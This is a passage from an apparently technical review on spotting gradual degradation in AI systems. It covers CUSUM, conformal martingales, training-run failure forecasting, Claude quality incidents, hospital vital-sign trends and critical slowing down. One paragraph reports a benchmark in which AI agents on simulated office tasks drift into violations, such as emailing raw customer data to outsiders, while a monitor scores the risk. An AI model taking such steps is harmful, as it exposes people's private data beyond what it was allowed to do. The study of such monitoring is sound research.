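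A signal whose behaviour changes while the system is healthy is even harder to turn into an alarm. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated walking robots and monitored a model's error in predicting each robot's next state. CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without this drift. Hong attributes this to non-stationarity, meaning that the behaviour of the prediction error changed over time even when nothing was wrong, and concludes that CUSUM and Page–Hinkley are fundamentally unsuited to such a signal.

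That conclusion is probably too strong. Dubey set CUSUM thresholds from the highest value that each healthy run reached, so they already allowed for ordinary movement. These higher thresholds may miss real drift. The calibration also has to match the system. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents built on a Qwen model and used it on agents built on Llama, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs.

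In some of Hong's tests, better calibration would not have helped. At one level of corruption, a one-legged robot fell over after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data.

Comparing a system with healthy ones at the same age can remove some of the ordinary change in its metrics. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested this on image encoders, which are networks that turn images into numerical features. The images were synthetic, so Kakati knew which factors had generated them and could measure when an encoder lost part of what it had learned. The monitors used only signals that need no labels, such as the training loss. Most of these signals kept improving through the decline, and the declining runs looked better than the others on eight of the eleven.

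Kakati ran CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley on each signal in two ways. The first compared a run with its own early epochs (blocks of training). The second took the change over ten epochs, subtracted the median change in healthy control runs at the same age, and divided by the controls' usual variation. For each signal and method, Kakati set the threshold at 1.1 times the highest value any control run reached.

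The control-based reference greatly reduced false alarms for one measure of how unevenly the features spread, and kept about the same number of timely ones. For an estimate of how many dimensions the features occupy, Page–Hinkley raised more timely alarms with this reference, but only among runs of one design, where it also raised alarms in most runs that did not decline.

The best combinations of standard signals, methods and references caught 9 of 26 declines. Kakati chose these combinations after seeing the results, and counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset, so some of the nine declines may have been caught only after they began.

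When Kakati used a signal built with knowledge of the hidden factors, the CUSUM and EWMA charts caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm in 13 runs, so the charts were not the main weakness. This knowledge isn't available in a real training run. Even that signal rose during the decline, so an operator who read a rise as good news would have been misled.

### Checking every week without more false alarms

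Checking every week raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many trend features does. Forty independent checks of one healthy assistant at the 5% level again give an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Anhøj and Olesen found the same effect with two-sided three-sigma limits, which gave false signals on about 10% of charts by 40 readings. Their own rules adjust for chart length and keep the rate near 5%, but that rate is for one look at a finished chart. Someone who checks after every reading has more chances to see a false signal.

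One solution is to set limits that give a chosen average time between false alarms, as those above do. A stronger solution, sequentially valid monitoring, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal martingales, which work like a series of bets. The monitor scores each graded case by how unusual it is, for example by the size of the model's error. The case's p-value is the share of scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

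A simplified bettor starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by $1.5 - p$ after each case. A strange case with $p = 0.1$ multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and an ordinary one with $p = 0.9$ multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is exactly 1 when nothing has changed, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth $M_t$ ever reaches $c$ times its starting value:

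$$P(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } M_t/M_0 \ge c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely. After a harmful change, small p-values become common and the wealth multiplies. Fourteen cases in a row with $p = 0.1$ would push it past 100. Like CUSUM, the method accumulates small departures and does not need a slope.

WATCH adds weights that count past cases more if their inputs resemble those the system now receives. The weights are meant to prevent alarms over harmless changes in users while still allowing the method to react when errors rise for similar inputs. In one test on medical spending data, the inputs shifted but the model's prediction intervals stayed as reliable as intended. Only the unweighted method raised an alarm.

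On the same data, WATCH took an average of 116 cases to raise an alarm after the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, compared with 537 for an earlier method with the same 1% limit. A variant took an average of 102 cases, but it guarantees only an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm. That weaker guarantee is often enough for a system that will run for years.

Prinster and colleagues had to correct the main theorem behind this guarantee after finding a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. An error rate that wanders from week to week violates this assumption, so the alarm can go off even when the wandering is harmless.

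WATCH also needs the correct answer for each case. An assistant with 400 audited outputs a week would produce 116 cases in about two days, but WATCH could raise an alarm only after reviewers had graded them.

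## What studies of AI systems have found

Very few studies of AI systems have compared a metric's trend with its current level, and the closest ones follow models in training rather than deployed services. Training runs are still useful evidence because researchers can repeat them dozens of times and date each failure exactly. The best evidence for deployed services is indirect and comes from accounts of how real degradations began, which suggest whether there was any trend to detect.

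### Sixty-four training runs and 31 failures

Bu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program includes a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. These estimates sometimes grow out of control, so an automatic guard stops a run if the critic's loss (a measure of its error) exceeds 100 million or its average estimate exceeds one million. The main data come from 64 runs of a walking robot called Walker2d. The runs differed only in their random seed, but the guard stopped 31 of them within 80,000 steps.

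The metric is the average size of the critic's estimates. The level is the logarithm of that average at step 15,000, and the trend is the logarithm's slope over the previous 10,000 steps. The guard stopped no run before step 33,000, so a correct prediction had a lead time of at least 18,000 steps. Each logistic model was fitted to 63 runs and then used to score the one left out.

| Features in the model | AUC |
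|---|---|
| Slope | 0.780 |
| Log level | 0.788 |
| Log level and slope | 0.786 |
| Raw level | 0.715 |
| Raw level and slope | 0.779 |

On its own, the slope predicts about as well as the log level, but adding it to the log level gives no improvement. The apparent gain of 0.065 in the last two rows is misleading, because the slope made up for a badly scaled level. Ranking the runs directly by level gives an AUC of 0.820, slightly above the slope's 0.807, and taking a logarithm does not change their order. The drop to 0.715 can only come from the leave-one-out procedure, which scores each run with a slightly different model. The raw levels were very uneven, with a median of about 1,000 and a maximum of nearly 13,000, and a logistic model fits such data poorly.

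Adding the slope to the log level significantly improved the model's fit (likelihood-ratio test, p = 0.004), but the slope's coefficient was negative, whereas Bu and colleagues' theory of how the estimates grow predicted a positive one. Of two runs at the same level, the model therefore assigned a lower risk to the one that had climbed faster.

Even the slope's negative sign is weak evidence, because level and slope had a correlation of 0.988. In standardised units, the coefficients were +7.64 for the level and −6.07 for the slope, so being one standard deviation above average on both raised a run's log-odds by only 1.57.

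These results do not show that trends are useless in general. The runs' starting points varied less than a third as much as their early climbs, so level and slope were far more closely correlated than they would be in a fleet of assistants doing different jobs.

A second set of 32 runs, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, did not show whether the slope adds early warning beyond the level either, because each measure alone separated the failed runs from the rest almost perfectly. The slope had an AUC of 0.978 and the level 0.974, and the correlation between them was 0.998.

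One result does favour the slope. Bu and colleagues turned each feature into a rule for abandoning a run at step 15,000, and counted the training steps saved. On Walker2d, the slope rule saved 444,000 steps and the level rule 333,000. On Ant, both saved 247,000. However, abandoning a healthy run wasted 80,000 steps, so the gap on Walker2d is smaller than the loss from two such mistakes.

Extending the slope as a straight line predicted the time of failure poorly. On Walker2d, the line reached the guard's stopping level a median of 32,000 steps too early, because the climbs flattened out. Predicting the same stopping time for every run was more accurate, with an average error of 11,310 steps, and a regression fitted to earlier failures was better still, with an average error of 7,850 steps. An operator may therefore need past cases that show how a metric usually climbs to forecast when it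 will reach a limit.

The outcome in this study is also narrower than degradation, because the guard reacts to the critic's numbers rather than to how well the robot walks. When Bu and colleagues instead looked for runs whose reward had fallen below half its earlier best, they found only one. With shorter averaging windows they found eight, and the slope did not predict them.

### Averages and accumulated history

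*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) came close to a second direct test. Small neural networks were trained to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a single coloured pixel in each training image showed which group the digit belonged to. Networks that relied on the pixel did badly on clean images. Degradation was defined as starting when accuracy on the two kinds of image differed by more than five percentage points and the gap lasted for most of the next 90 steps. A logistic model was used to predict this onset up to 200 steps ahead from nine metrics, such as the loss and the network's confidence, recorded over the previous 100 training steps.

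| What the model used from each metric | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | False-alarm rate in runs that never degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 63% | 75% to 82% |
| Average over 100 steps | 71% | 9% to 13% |
| Current value, average, standard deviation and slope | 74% | 3% |

Eight of the 11 points gained over the current value came from averaging, as one would expect if noise is the main problem with the latest reading. The other three points came from a package of features that included the slope, so the slope may have contributed anywhere from none to all of them.

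The lower false-alarm rate is better evidence for the package. The rate fell in all three sets of runs, although two of these contained only 6 and 10 runs without a degradation. Part of the difference may also reflect how readily each model raised alarms, because each used a threshold of 50% predicted risk instead of one chosen to catch the same number of degradations. The extra features did not carry over well to a different type of network. Without retraining, the model that used only averages was right 61% of the time on that network, and the full package was right 58% of the time.

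Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, found that recent change improved a forecast but not the alarms based on it. They gave AI agents simulated office tasks in which a series of harmless steps could end in a violation. For example, an agent might read customer records, summarise them and then email the raw data to outsiders. After each step, a monitor assigned one of five risk levels, from safe to violated.

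Predictions of the next risk level from the current level alone were correct 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level, which shows whether the risk has just risen, increased this to 81.6%, but it did not improve the alarms. Both versions caught 94.7% of the runs with a violation and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe ones.

The test included only 72 runs, 38 of them with violations, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The risk level also already includes some history, since it depends on the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool the agent has used so far. An operator can design a level this way when past events stay dangerous, and the trend can then add less information.

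### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related question on a larger scale in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, using Tea Leaves, a benchmark of 682 real training runs. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run and predicts the rest, and its skill score is measured against the persistence forecast. They also applied the method to AI research agents, tracking each agent's best score so far on its task.

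| What the forecaster predicts | Best language model's skill | Best curve fitter's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Metrics in runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Progress of a single research agent | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The language models outperform the curve fitter partly because they also read the run's settings, description and code, while the curve fitter uses only the numbers. On reward curves, for example, the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43.

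Past readings are most useful on loss curves, which fall smoothly and usually have a familiar shape. Knowing that shape is important for forecasting. On a subset of 86 runs, two general-purpose time-series models had errors 22% and 71% larger than those of a forecast that simply repeated the last value.

Rewards are much noisier, so the last value is harder to improve on as a forecast. The publicly shared runs were difficult to forecast mainly because their logs were sparse. Zhao and colleagues thinned well-recorded curves from 59 readings per window to 7 and added similar noise, which reproduced 95% of the gap in the lowest error that a fitted curve could reach. A trend visible in a dense log can therefore disappear if the operator records the metric less often.

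For single research agents, no forecaster did better than assuming the score would stay at its last value. An agent's best score stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, and the language models kept predicting gains that did not happen. Forecasts were better when they combined all the runs on one task. Using the first fifth of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Its rank correlation with the actual gains was 0.72, compared with 0.54 for the best simpler method. An operator might learn more from combined changes across many similar systems than from recent changes in one system, though this test did not involve degradation.

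### Warning of failed training runs

Tea Leaves also includes a test that is closer to early warning. Zhao and colleagues matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy runs. The failures included cases such as the reward collapsing or the loss jumping and never recovering. Every monitor received a window that covered 10% of the run and ended shortly before the failure. For healthy runs, the window covered the same part of training.

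| Monitor | AUC, 2% of the run before failure | AUC, 5% before | AUC, 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model of the main metric | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Decision trees using statistics of the curves | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Curve fitter's forecast of a sharp worsening | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The first two rows offer the closest comparison of level and trend here, but it is a loose one. The trees differ from the logistic model in both inputs and method, so the 0.07 gain at the shortest lead time cannot be attributed to the use of recent change.

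The monitor in the last row extended each curve and rated a run as higher risk if the forecast showed a large change for the worse. It ranked failing runs no better than chance, even though the same curve fitter had a skill of 0.62 on ordinary loss curves, so a method that forecasts a metric's normal course well may still fail to predict a break in it.

A second test imitated live use. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points and was allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. The decision trees caught the most failures, 41% (interval 32% to 51%). Random alarms with the same allowance would catch roughly 20%. Language models caught 22% to 36%, and a simple rule that reacted to spikes in the loss caught 17%.

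One threshold, set on KL divergence, caught 51% of the failures. KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference version. Zhao and colleagues rightly left this threshold out of the comparison, since 38 of the 100 failures had been defined by a rise in KL divergence.

The amount of warning also depended on the type of failure. For collapses in reward, the AUC of the best numerical monitor fell from 0.81 close to the failure to 0.53 at the longest lead times. For sudden rises in KL divergence, it was at or below chance once the lead time exceeded 10% of the run. Recent readings also gave better predictions than a mix of early and recent ones. Two language models had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.74 with the last 10% of readings, but 0.69 when half of the readings came from the start of the run. Most of the usable warning came late, as it did for AI agents, whose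 early steps barely predicted failure within a task.

### Quality drops that began with a change to the system

A trend can give early warning only if a decline builds up before it becomes serious. The published accounts of quality declines in Claude mostly describe sudden drops. The table combines dates from Anthropic's two postmortems and its status reports, which Willison (2025) quotes.

| Began | What went wrong | Ended |
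|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers | 4 September |
| 26 August 2025 | A separate fault affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 answers | 5 September |
| 29 August 2025 | A load-balancing change misrouted many more requests | 4 September |
| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code's default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | A caching fault kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 10 April |
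| 16 April 2026 | A change to the prompt restricted Claude Code's answers | 20 April |

Users reported the problems in both years. In 2026, Anthropic's tests had shown that the lower reasoning effort gave only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but the change stayed in place for almost five weeks.

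The 2026 faults also show how several step changes can look like one slow decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each fault affected different users at different times. The caching fault, for example, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that it made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive".

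Suppose two faulty releases each add one percentage point to an assistant's error rate, so that eight weekly readings are 5%, 5%, 6%, 6%, 6%, 7%, 7% and 7%. The readings look like a steady climb of 0.32 points per week, but the error rate will keep rising only if someone ships another faulty release, as is also true after a single jump. The interviewing agent's quality index moved mostly in steps, so its changes can also look like a steady trend.

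Postmortems probably exaggerate how common step changes are, because a change with a known date is easier to explain in a report than a slow decline with many small causes, which may never be reported. These accounts also come from one company, and they describe when each fault began but don't include a weekly quality metric for testing a trend.

### Long failures that were not slow declines

Some failures last for weeks without getting worse. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs using language models. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days while automated checks showed no problems.

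Wu does not chart metrics over time, but most of the causes Wu describes suggest a sudden change rather than a gradual one. One program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without a filter for five days. A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking backups to an external drive, and the backups were presumably failing as completely in the first week as in the last.

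At least one failure built up gradually. An evening summary failed on two consecutive days because jobs earlier in the day had used up a provider's free quota. A chart of quota use might have given a few hours' warning, as a chart of disk use can before a disk fills up.

People found about 70% of the incidents by reading the system's output, for instance when a summary looked unusually shallow. Automated tests found almost none, partly because the study covered only silent failures, which excluded any that the tests caught at once. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the existing checks could have caught them in advance. The checks would have fully caught none of them and gave partial early warning of only two. In 12 cases, the cause involved something that no check had ever covered. Tracking how fast the existing metrics were changing would not have helped in those cases,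 because nobody was measuring the relevant quantity.

Hardware can also fail without a gradual warning. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026) studied failures of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, at a computing centre in Göttingen. They distinguish gradual problems, such as rising temperatures, from detachments, in which a computer suddenly loses contact with a GPU.

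For the five detachments with complete data, temperature, power and usage gave little or no consistent warning. The clearest sign was that the GPU's readings disappeared, at or just after the time of failure. In June 2025, the centre's health check detected one detachment many hours after the readings had disappeared, so an alarm for missing data would still have helped detect the failure sooner. The readings were ten minutes apart and would have missed any shorter warning signs.

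Bidollahkhani and colleagues also tested detectors on gradual temperature changes. When only 1% of time windows could trigger an alarm, the detectors that used GPU data alone had a median lead time of zero. Adding data about the monitoring system, such as slow or missing readings, raised the median for one detector to 15 minutes. The features included a temperature slope, but the researchers did not test it separately. The events were periods of unusual temperature readings, not confirmed failures, so these lead times are weak evidence of how early a trend would warn of a breakdown.

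### Where gradual decline does appear

The clearest gradual declines come from models that stayed the same while their data changed. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) studied models that the bank ING uses to forecast its servers' processor and memory needs over the next two weeks. They trained one model for each of 16 series, which recorded processor and memory use on eight machines, and left the models unchanged for the rest of a nine-month record.

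The forecast error for memory rose gradually on five of the eight machines and suddenly on the other three. The error for processor use was mostly steady, although on one machine it rose sharply in the first weeks and then came back down, and on another it rose between weeks 20 and 25. This classification is based on charts, not a formal test, but at least five of the 16 series seem to have had the kind of lasting slope that could help a forecast.

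The contrast with the Claude faults is plausible because a new release or a configuration error changes a system all at once, whereas customers and workloads can change over months while the model stays the same. An operator therefore has more reason to try a trend feature on a model that nobody has updated for a long time than on one that changes every week. This is an inference from a few cases, and the ING study did not test whether the slope of the error predicted later errors better than the current error did.

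Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested an alarm for changes in the data. The detector compared recent readings with an eight-week reference period and applied an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart to the similarity between them. Retraining a model only after an alarm required 50% to 67% fewer retrainings than a monthly schedule, with similar accuracy for most series. The main exception was a machine whose usage changed suddenly and often. Its memory forecasts had 19% higher error than with monthly retraining. The researchers suggest that the detector missed some changes because it pauses after each alarm to collect a new reference period.

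Gradual decline can also happen within a single task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that in long tasks with many dependent steps, AI agents' accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. An operator who records only whether the whole task succeeded would not see this decline until the task had failed.

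## What hospitals, ecology and control engineering have found

Nurses on hospital wards measure each patient's breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation several times a day, but most warning scores use only the latest values. Researchers studying whether recent change would improve these scores face the same question as operators of AI systems, but they can test it on thousands of events instead of 18. Ecologists and engineers have instead studied trends in how much a metric fluctuates and how slowly it recovers from a disturbance.

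### Vital signs on hospital wards

Even in hospitals, few good studies have tested whether trends in vital signs help predict deterioration. For *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (2019), Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues searched four databases for studies of adults in emergency departments and on ordinary wards. They screened 7,366 references, read 35 papers in full and accepted two, both analyses of past hospital records. They judged both to have a moderate risk of bias, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low for one and very low for the other.

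The study with the very low rating, by Kellett and colleagues, covered 44,531 admissions to a Canadian hospital. The researchers gave each vital sign points for how abnormal it was, then compared the average in the first five days of a stay with the average in the last five. Points for breathing rate rose from 0.92 to 1.46 among patients who died and fell from 0.24 to 0.10 among survivors, but none of the trends was statistically significant. They did not compare the trends with a baseline that used the current value. To pick the last five days, they had to know when each patient died. Patients who died stayed for only eight days on average, so their first and last five days must often have overlapped.

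The better evidence comes from Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson (2016), in *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration*, whose baseline did include the current value. They analysed 269,999 admissions to five hospitals, of which 16,452 ended in death on the ward, a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care. At the start of each four-hour block, a model estimated the risk of such an event within the block. It used either a vital sign's current value alone or that value and one trend feature, such as the slope of the previous six values. The researchers fitted the models on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest. Brekke and colleagues list the best and worst trend feature for each vital sign:

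| Vital sign | AUC, current value only | AUC with the best trend feature | AUC with the worst trend feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.70 | 0.73 (highest value so far) | 0.69 (lowest value so far) |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.59 | 0.63 (lowest value so far) | 0.57 (slope or latest change) |
| Heart rate | 0.63 | 0.66 (slope) | 0.63 (latest change) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.61 | 0.64 (slope) | 0.61 (latest change or smoothed value) |
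| Temperature | 0.57 | 0.58 (slope, latest change or standard deviation) | 0.57 (several) |

On average across the vital signs, adding the slope raised the AUC by 0.013 and adding the lowest value so far raised it by 0.012, while adding the latest change lowered it by 0.002. The full model, which included trends, reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for current values alone.

Noise probably explains much of why the slope improved predictions more than the latest change did. If readings have independent errors, a slope through six of them has about a sixth of the standard error of the difference between two. The test data contained about 6,600 events, so the standard error of a change in AUC is about 0.002. The slope's average gain is therefore far too large to be chance, but the latest change may have had no effect on predictions rather than making them worse.

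It is less clear how much of the rise from 0.74 to 0.78 came from the direction of change and how much from averaging out noise. For blood pressure, adding a smoothed value to the current one left the AUC at 0.61, while adding the slope raised it to 0.64, so direction probably mattered. For breathing rate and oxygen saturation, the best feature was the most abnormal value so far, which reflects how ill the patient has been but doesn't show whether they are now getting better or worse.

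Transfers to intensive care made up 80% of the outcome events, and doctors who decide on a transfer can see the patient's chart. If they move patients partly because a vital sign is getting worse, the trend will predict transfers even if it adds no information about the illness. An AI operator who counts every intervention as an incident would have the same problem.

*Does adding risk-trends to survival models improve in-hospital mortality predictions?* reports a nested comparison of the kind described earlier. The study's authors added one trend indicator at a time to an existing survival model:

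| Indicator added | Fall in deviance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Change in risk score since the trend began | 86.4 | < 0.0001 |
| Change in risk score since the previous day | 49.5 | < 0.0001 |
| Number of consecutive days with a trend | 12.0 | 0.0005 |
| Relative change since the previous day | 0.2 | 0.64 |

The size of a sustained change was much more informative than its duration in days, which fits the poor performance of alarms that count successive rises. But even the largest improvement was under 0.2% of the model's total deviance of 46,390, so the gain in prediction may have been tiny.

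In a more recent study, *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, Loisa, Kallonen and colleagues (2022) followed 11,331 patients in three Finnish hospitals. The score combines several vital signs, and a higher value means a sicker patient. Among the 110 patients who died on days 4 to 7, the median score rose from 5 on the first day to 6 on the third. Among the others, it fell from 1.5 to 1. These results support the use of trends less strongly than they first appear to, because the patients who died already had a higher median score on the first day.

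The researchers measured the trend before the deaths they wanted to predict, which is an improvement on the Canadian study. But they fitted separate lines for patients who died and patients who survived, and did not compare the trend against a baseline model that included the current score. By the third day, the typical score was already 6 for patients who died and 1 for survivors. The study therefore shows that deaths tend to follow rising scores, but not that a patient whose score has risen to 6 is in more danger than one whose score has been 6 throughout.

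A neural network can use the whole history without anyone choosing a trend feature. Su, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Improved inpatient deterioration detection in general wards by using time-series vital signs*, trained one to predict cardiac arrests in a Taiwanese hospital. Its AUC was 0.688 with vital signs from the last eight hours and 0.808 with those from the last 48. This gap overstates the benefit of the longer history, because a simpler method already reached 0.729 with eight hours of data. The test patients had only 37 cardiac arrests, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.05. The network missed several sudden collapses, including one from a blood clot in the lung after a caesarean.

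More frequent readings do not necessarily make slopes more useful. *Association of Continuously Measured Vital Signs With Respiratory Insufficiency* studied continuously monitored COVID-19 patients. The average of each vital sign was strongly associated with breathing failure, but the slope and standard deviation were less informative. The researchers suggest that frequent readings pick up more peaks and troughs from patients' ordinary activity.

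### When a system recovers more slowly

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before they shift abruptly to a different state. Researchers call the shift a tipping point and the slowing recovery critical slowing down. Similarly, a marble nudged in a bowl takes longer to roll back if the bowl is shallower, and doesn't roll back at all if the bowl is flat. Slower recovery could in principle give warning while a metric's average is still normal.

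The simplest model describes how far a metric $x$ is from its normal value:

$$dx = -\lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The recovery rate $\lambda$ pulls the metric back towards normal, while random disturbances $dW$, scaled by $\sigma$, push it away. Without disturbances, a departure shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\lambda d}$ over a time $d$. Recovery removes variance at a rate of $2\lambda$ times the variance, and disturbances add $\sigma^2$, so the two balance when

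$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \text{autocorrelation at lag } d = e^{-\lambda d}$$

Autocorrelation is the correlation between readings taken a time $d$ apart. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

Suppose an automatic controller adds and removes servers to keep an AI service's average response time at 500 milliseconds, and it corrects disturbances more slowly as spare capacity runs out. With $\sigma$ at 20 milliseconds per square root of an hour, the model gives:

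| Recovery rate (per hour) | Time to halve a disturbance | Standard deviation | Autocorrelation after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42 minutes | 14 ms | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 83 minutes | 20 ms | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 166 minutes | 28 ms | 0.78 |

The average response time is 500 milliseconds in every row, so an alarm on the average would not go off. The standard deviation doubles between the first row and the last. It would also double if the recovery rate stayed at 1.0 and the disturbances became twice as large, but the autocorrelation would then remain at 0.37. An operator who tracks both the standard deviation and the autocorrelation can therefore tell slower recovery from larger disturbances.

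### Drones close to losing control

Engineers have recently tested this idea on machines with feedback control. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew four-propeller drones after cutting pieces off the propeller blades. One drone consistently lost control when about 30% of a blade was missing, and occasionally at 15%. With 10% missing, it still flew almost the same path as an undamaged drone because the controller compensated.

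The researchers calculated the autocorrelation of rotor speeds in 247 flights. The probability that a damaged drone had a higher autocorrelation than an undamaged one, which is equivalent to the AUC, was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. The signal was therefore weak at 10% damage and moderately strong at 15%. It did not show how close the drone was to losing control, and it was useful only in comparison with normal flights. A drone already close to instability during those reference flights might have given no clear warning.

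In a second study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) turned the signal into an alarm. It compared recent autocorrelations with those from normal flights and with the high values expected near a tipping point. Across four drones, the alarm detected 90 of 91 losses of control and went off in five of 31 normal flights. It forecast at most 0.9 seconds ahead, which the researchers consider long enough for an automatic controller to respond.

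On one of the drones, a version of the alarm that used no data from actual failures detected all 34 losses of control, as did the version that used such data. The same settings, apart from new reference flights and some adjusted windows, also worked on two other drones with a different kind of failure. Predictions of when failure would occur were much less reliable, with an average error of about three seconds on one of those two drones.

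These results depend on very frequent readings. The drones recorded rotor speeds 500 times per second, and the main tests calculated each autocorrelation from 50 readings, or a tenth of a second of flight. Collecting 50 readings from weekly audits of an AI assistant would take almost a year. The researchers also excluded collisions and sudden breakages, which happen too fast for slowing down to appear first.

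### False alarms and short records

Ecologists have looked for the same signals before fish stocks collapse or clear lakes turn green. They usually calculate the variance or autocorrelation in a sliding window and check whether it is rising. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often this works. For each of three records, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then simulated 500 series from each model and set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the stable series would trigger it.

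| Record | Readings | Tipping points caught by rising variance | Tipping points caught by comparing the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated animal population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

In two of the three cases, rising variance detected tipping points no better than random alarms, which would catch 5% of them. To catch 90%, it would have raised false alarms in 49% to 93% of the stable series. One reason is that successive windows share most of their readings, so an indicator can rise steadily by chance. In one stable simulation, the autocorrelation had a rank correlation of 0.7 with time.

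The model comparison did much better on the same series because it tested directly whether the recovery rate was falling. However, the simulated systems followed the models that the method assumed, so real systems will probably be harder.

Studying only past collapses can make warning signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, also from 2012, Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that had changed state purely by chance, and found that the usual indicators gave more false positives than normal. The indicators often rise before such a change even though nothing about the system has weakened. An operator who examines error rates only before known incidents risks mistaking a chance rise for a warning.

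Variance can also rise for reasons unrelated to a tipping point. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never tip. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) gives a simple example, in which the noise gradually gets louder. Masuda's method raises an alarm only if the variance accelerates as theory predicts. It detected the approaching tipping point in all 100 runs of one simulated system, though its estimates of where that point lay were often wrong. Each run had up to 50 successive stages, and the variance at each stage was calculated from 100 readings.

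The mathematics also explains why warning tends to come late. In the standard model of a tipping point, variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, so it has only doubled by the time the system is three-quarters of the way there.

Tests on real lakes have been discouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from nine lakes. The best group of methods, which combined several series, classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly ones correctly, and the uncertainty intervals for both included 50%. This was despite the researchers choosing the data preparation that worked best on the lakes that did tip. A machine-learning model recognised 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a tipping point, but it also raised false alarms for 80% of those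 that were not.

Part of the problem was that most of the abrupt changes were not tipping points. Only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type met the researchers' criteria for a tipping point. Others may have shifted because conditions in the lake changed abruptly, and theory does not predict a slower recovery before that kind of shift.

### Signals that disappear

Even a true tipping point may give no visible warning. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, studied the case where the available metric mixes the part of the system that is losing stability with parts that are not. The metric's variance is then the sum of two terms, only one of which grows. The growing term always dominates eventually, but if it starts small, it may do so only just before the tipping point. An operator who does not know about the mixture will think the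 system is further from the tipping point than it is.

Audits add this kind of stable noise. Suppose an assistant's true error rate fluctuates around its normal value with a variance of 0.1 (in squared percentage points), and slower recovery quadruples that to 0.4. Sampling error in audits of 400 outputs adds another 1.19, so the variance of the readings rises by only 23%, from 1.29 to 1.59. A variance estimated from 20 weekly readings has a standard error of about 32%, so the operator would have little chance of noticing the increase.

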